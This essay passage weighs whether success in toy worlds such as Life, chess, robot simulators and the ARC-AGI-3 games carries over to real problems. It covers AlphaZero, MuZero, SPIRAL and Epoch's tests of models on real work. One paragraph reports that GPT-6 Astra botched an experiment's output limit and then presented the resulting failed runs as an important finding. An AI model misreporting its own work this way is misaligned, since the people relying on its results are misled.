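The discussion under Flint's post raised harder problems. A random region of Life soon settles into "ash", a scattering of small patterns that stay still or repeat. A machine has to clear the ash before it can draw anything, and nobody knew how. One commenter tried to cut a path by firing gliders along twenty adjacent lanes, but it didn't work as he had hoped. By late 2021, after more experiments by Life enthusiasts, Dave Greene reported that a reliable way of clearing ash looked much more likely than before, though it was still unproven.

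Several commenters argued that even a successful machine would be ordinary engineering, not AI. Ash is much the same everywhere, so one method of clearing it should work across the whole grid, and the builder could choose that method in advance. Finding the method might take great intelligence, but the machine would only repeat it. Another commenter observed that a real AI would have to learn the rules of its world, whereas here the designer already knows them.

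These objections seriously weaken Flint's conjecture. He also accepted that trees and bacteria start small and spread as his patterns do, and another commenter replied that only some of these things are intelligent. But his question is still useful for seeing that hiding the current state and making the world enormous may not be enough to require general intelligence, since a fixed routine can succeed if the unknown parts are all alike.

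### Are toy worlds unrepresentative?

Dreyfus, Brooks and Binmore had different targets, but we can combine their objections into one argument:

1. In a toy world, the solver starts with the possible states, the rules, the current state and the goal, and nothing else interferes.
2. In real problems, people have to work out most of these for themselves.
3. Working them out is the hard part.
4. A method that has never had to do this probably can't.
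5. Success in toy worlds is therefore poor evidence of success on real problems.

The opening premise confuses what the designer knows with what the solver knows. SHRDLU received everything its designer knew about the table. But a designer can also give a learner only raw observations and see whether it finds the rules. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and they had to know Newton's law themselves to tell that the network hadn't found it. For this kind of test, a world its designer fully understands is better than a real one.

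People usually have to work out for themselves what matters in a real problem, but there are important exceptions. In mathematics, the axioms, the rules of proof and the goal can all be explicit, as they are for the Riemann hypothesis. Breaking a known code is similar. These are themselves real problems, so there is no need to ask how closely they resemble one.

The same examples count against the claim that working out the states, rules and goal is always the hard part. The Riemann hypothesis remained unproven for 167 years after Riemann stated it. The claim is much more plausible for a café or a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Real problems can be hard to specify or hard to solve, and many are both.

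The premise about untried methods is sound for a program like SHRDLU, which could not add new kinds of objects to its list. It is less convincing for a system that learns, because the same learning method might find the rules of a block world or of a kitchen. Experiments are needed to determine whether skills learned in one carry over to the other.

The conclusion therefore holds for toy worlds in which the solver is given the rules, a full view and a clear goal. Success there is good evidence that a system can search and calculate, but little evidence of whether it can decide what to search for. Designers can test part of that ability by hiding the rules, making observations less precise or leaving the goal vague. It is harder to test how a system copes with something its designer never imagined. *Dwarf Fortress* produced such a surprise by accident when its cats got drunk, although this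 still followed from rules that someone had written.

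## Which results from toy worlds have held up outside them

If toy worlds leave out the hard part of real problems, success in them should rarely carry over, and there are now enough cases to check whether it does. A finished system might work somewhere new, or only the method that produced it might. Sometimes only what people learned from building it carries over.

### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero

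Deep Blue's skill at chess did not transfer to other tasks. Its engineers at IBM gave it the rules, a library of opening moves and about 8,000 features for scoring a position, such as the safety of the king. It examined up to 200 million positions per second and learned very little on its own. The features don't apply outside chess, and IBM retired the machine after it beat Kasparov.

Deep Blue showed that fast search and a good scoring formula were enough to win at chess without general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have it. Search is also useful outside games, and programmers were using it long before Deep Blue. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) mentions its use in logistics and chemical synthesis.

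DeepMind's AlphaZero, first described in 2017, started with the rules of a game and no human advice on how to play it. For each position, a neural network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The program then explores possible continuations, each time following the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average result of 0.10 and a P of 0.5, so A scores 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. It has tried move B only 4 times, with an average of 0.05 and a P of 0.1, so B scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The search looks at B next, although A has done better so far.

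AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Training moved the network's probabilities towards the share of visits that the search had given each move, and its estimates of who would win towards the actual results. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. AlphaZero later won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

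Each game needed its own network, so the finished chess player, like Deep Blue, could only play chess. But the method worked unchanged for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and DeepMind then applied it to other problems by rewriting them as games. In AlphaTensor (2022), each move stands for one multiplication in a procedure for multiplying matrices, and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 with 47 multiplications instead of 49. AlphaProof searched for proofs in the language Lean and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

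AlphaZero's method carried over to these problems, which have little to do with chess but share the features it relies on. The rules are exact, a computer can check success, and the program can practise as much as its hardware allows.

Unlike its predecessor AlphaZero, MuZero, which appeared in *Nature* in 2020, can plan without being given the rules. One part of its network turns the screen or board into a list of numbers. A second part predicts how a move will change that list and what reward will follow, and a third suggests moves and estimates the final result. MuZero searches ahead using only these predictions, which need to capture what helps in choosing moves but don't have to reproduce the screen or board. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi and set new records on Atari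 video games.

MuZero still had a good deal of help. It was given the available moves and the score or result of each game, and it played billions of frames of each Atari game, or years of play at normal speed. DeepMind later used it in video compression, where software must divide a limited amount of data among the frames. Mandhane and colleagues (2022) rewarded MuZero for beating its own earlier results, and it reduced file sizes by about 6% at the same picture quality. Video compression is a practical problem whose rules nobody wrote out for the program, but it has a numerical goal and allows endless practice on recorded videos.

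AlphaZero has also given people real understanding, though only of chess. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted unfamiliar ideas from its network and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions based on the same ideas.

### From simulated robots to real ones

In robotics, the trained system itself has to work outside the toy world. A robot can practise in a simulator without breaking anything, but the same network then has to control a real machine, which the simulator never matches exactly.

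Suppose a robot has to push a block so that it slides 20 cm. A block that starts at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.4 in the simulator, the robot learns to start the block at 1.25 metres per second. If μ is 0.3 on the real table, the same starting speed sends the block nearly 27 cm.

One remedy is to train on many simulators, each with a different μ. No single speed then works every time, so a robot that gets more than one try has to learn a more flexible rule. It can push once, measure the distance d in centimetres, and multiply its speed by √(20/d) for the next push. In this example the second push is at 1.08 metres per second, and the block stops in the right place. The rule doesn't use μ, so it also works on tables where nobody has measured μ.

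OpenAI used this approach, called domain randomisation, to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019. The simulator varied the size and weight of the cube, the friction of the fingers and many other quantities, and the program widened the ranges whenever the network did well. Training covered about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The network had a memory, which it seems to have used much as the robot in the example uses its first push. When OpenAI changed the simulated physics partway through an attempt, the network slowed down and then recovered.

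The real hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26. A standard algorithm computed which faces to turn, so the network had learned only to handle the cube. Sensors inside the cube also measured how its faces were turned. Even so, a network trained entirely in simulation could do a delicate task with a real hand.

More recent work combines simulation with measurements from the real robot. In *ASAP* (2025), He, Gao and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid robot to copy athletes' movements, including jumps, and then ran the learned movements on a real one. They replayed the real robot's commands in the simulator and trained a second network to adjust each command so that the simulated robot moved as the real one had. After more practice in the corrected simulator, the robot copied the movements more accurately than with domain randomisation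 alone. Collecting the real data damaged two robots.

These systems transferred to the real world because the goal stayed the same and the missing facts were mostly numbers, such as friction and motor strength. Engineers could list these quantities in advance and vary or correct them. Neither varying nor correcting them prepares a robot for a kind of object or event that the simulator can't represent.

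### Language models that play simple games

A game might also teach a method of thinking that is useful elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, then tested them on unrelated mathematics and science questions.

Kuhn poker uses three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and either may bet one more. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet loses two chips by calling, because the jack never wins, and one chip by folding. To work this out, a player takes each case in turn and compares the average results, which is also a useful habit in mathematics.

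One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. It received a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because one side can be easier to play than the other, Liu and colleagues subtracted each side's average reward from the reward it received. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for the first and +0.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models soon stopped writing out any reasoning, and their test scores fell.

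The comparison that matters most is with imitation, in which the models trained on 25,000 games played by a larger model. These are average scores over eight tests:

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
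| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play had the best average for every model, although imitation did better on two of the eight tests for Llama. Training on Kuhn poker alone took the first model to 43.4, so variety mattered less than one might expect. The choice of opponent mattered more, and training against random moves failed. Against a fixed language model, win rates rose from 0% to 62.5%, but test scores levelled off, probably because the model had learned that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the opponent improved at the same rate as the player.

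The three "base" models, which had not yet had the usual training in answering questions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two that had been trained this way gained 2.0 and 1.4. Self-play may therefore have mostly drawn out abilities that the models already had from reading text. Shao and colleagues (2025) had found that a Qwen mathematics model improved greatly even when its rewards were random. But training against random moves failed, and Octothinker improved although it isn't a Qwen model. Both results count against the simplest version of this explanation. Still, ordinary tuning produced nearly the same playing strength. On six games against a fixed opponent, a Qwen model tuned to follow instructions won 57.6% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on three of those games.

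Liu and colleagues also used another language model to look for reasoning habits. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while calculation of average results appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The similar rates of case-by-case analysis are consistent with transfer from poker to mathematics, but mathematicians use it anyway, so its presence doesn't show that the model learned it from poker.

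Together, these results are better evidence for toy worlds than those from training on cellular automata, where choosing better starting weights often removed the benefit. But the skill transferred from the games to another closed setting, since each test question contains everything needed to answer it and has one correct answer.

### Games that hide their rules

A designer can give players of a toy world less help by keeping its rules secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, did this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, select a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

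Each game has several levels. The first is easy and lets the player discover the basic controls, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so players would have to rely on very general ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide.

If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and an AI system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, up to a limit slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A system that tries every possibility therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually completes the level. Later levels count for more.

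ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games, with ten people on each, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that someone has solved each game on a first try, not that a typical person solves them all.

When the test came out in March 2026, no leading AI model reached 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly that changed:

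| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in November, while some smaller new models remained below 3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains part of the rise. The model's best score was 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between turns, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning and compress it when it became too long. In the second setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it invented for each game. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people even after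 they could finish the games.

The low scores in March may also have had causes other than an inability to discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the original test, cleared every level of all five, so the visual format was probably part of the difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* argues against this explanation. With custom supporting software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game in the same visual format, but stayed at 0% on another. The text games copied public games, which are easier than the private ones behind the official scores, so neither result establishes why those scores were low.

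The near-perfect scores show that models can work out the rules and goals of small unfamiliar games, but some of that ability may come from practice on many similar games. Anyone who can write one game with hidden rules can have a computer write thousands, check the solutions automatically and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this may have happened with the two earlier ARC tests, because Gemini 3 correctly used their numbering of colours in its reasoning without being told it. The designers tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games different from the public ones.

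### Scores on real work

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that real tasks, like the test's games, require dealing with novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting. After GPT-6 nearly completed the test, ARC Prize stressed that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported on six models that had tried tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None of them did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which both had near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games.

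Epoch had run a similar test a month earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements.

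Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information.

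In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a mistaken idea about the rules soon leads to moves that don't work, and it is obvious whether a level is finished. The faulty experiment, by contrast, produced numbers that looked like results, so the model needed to check whether its own set-up was to blame. The lack of a clear sign of success best explains this failure. Epoch's graders had a list of requirements, but much of what makes a chart or an experiment good is hard to state in advance.

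Some of the gap comes from how the two tests are scored. Epoch treats a task as failed if the work would need revision, so a model can do most of it well and still fail. Hong and colleagues add that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean handling 65% of the difficulty, since models may be meeting the easier ones. The tasks are also longer and involve ordinary office software. Complexity can cause trouble in toy worlds too. In the card-based video game *Slay the Spire*, Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win about 85%.

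The Remote Labor Index, a second measure of real work, gives similar results. It consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, a large improvement, but more than four-fifths of its projects still fell below the standard a client would accept.

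Epoch's finding that no attempts succeeded also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A basic chart has a known purpose and a person can check it at a glance, which makes the task more like a toy world than the rest of Epoch's work is.
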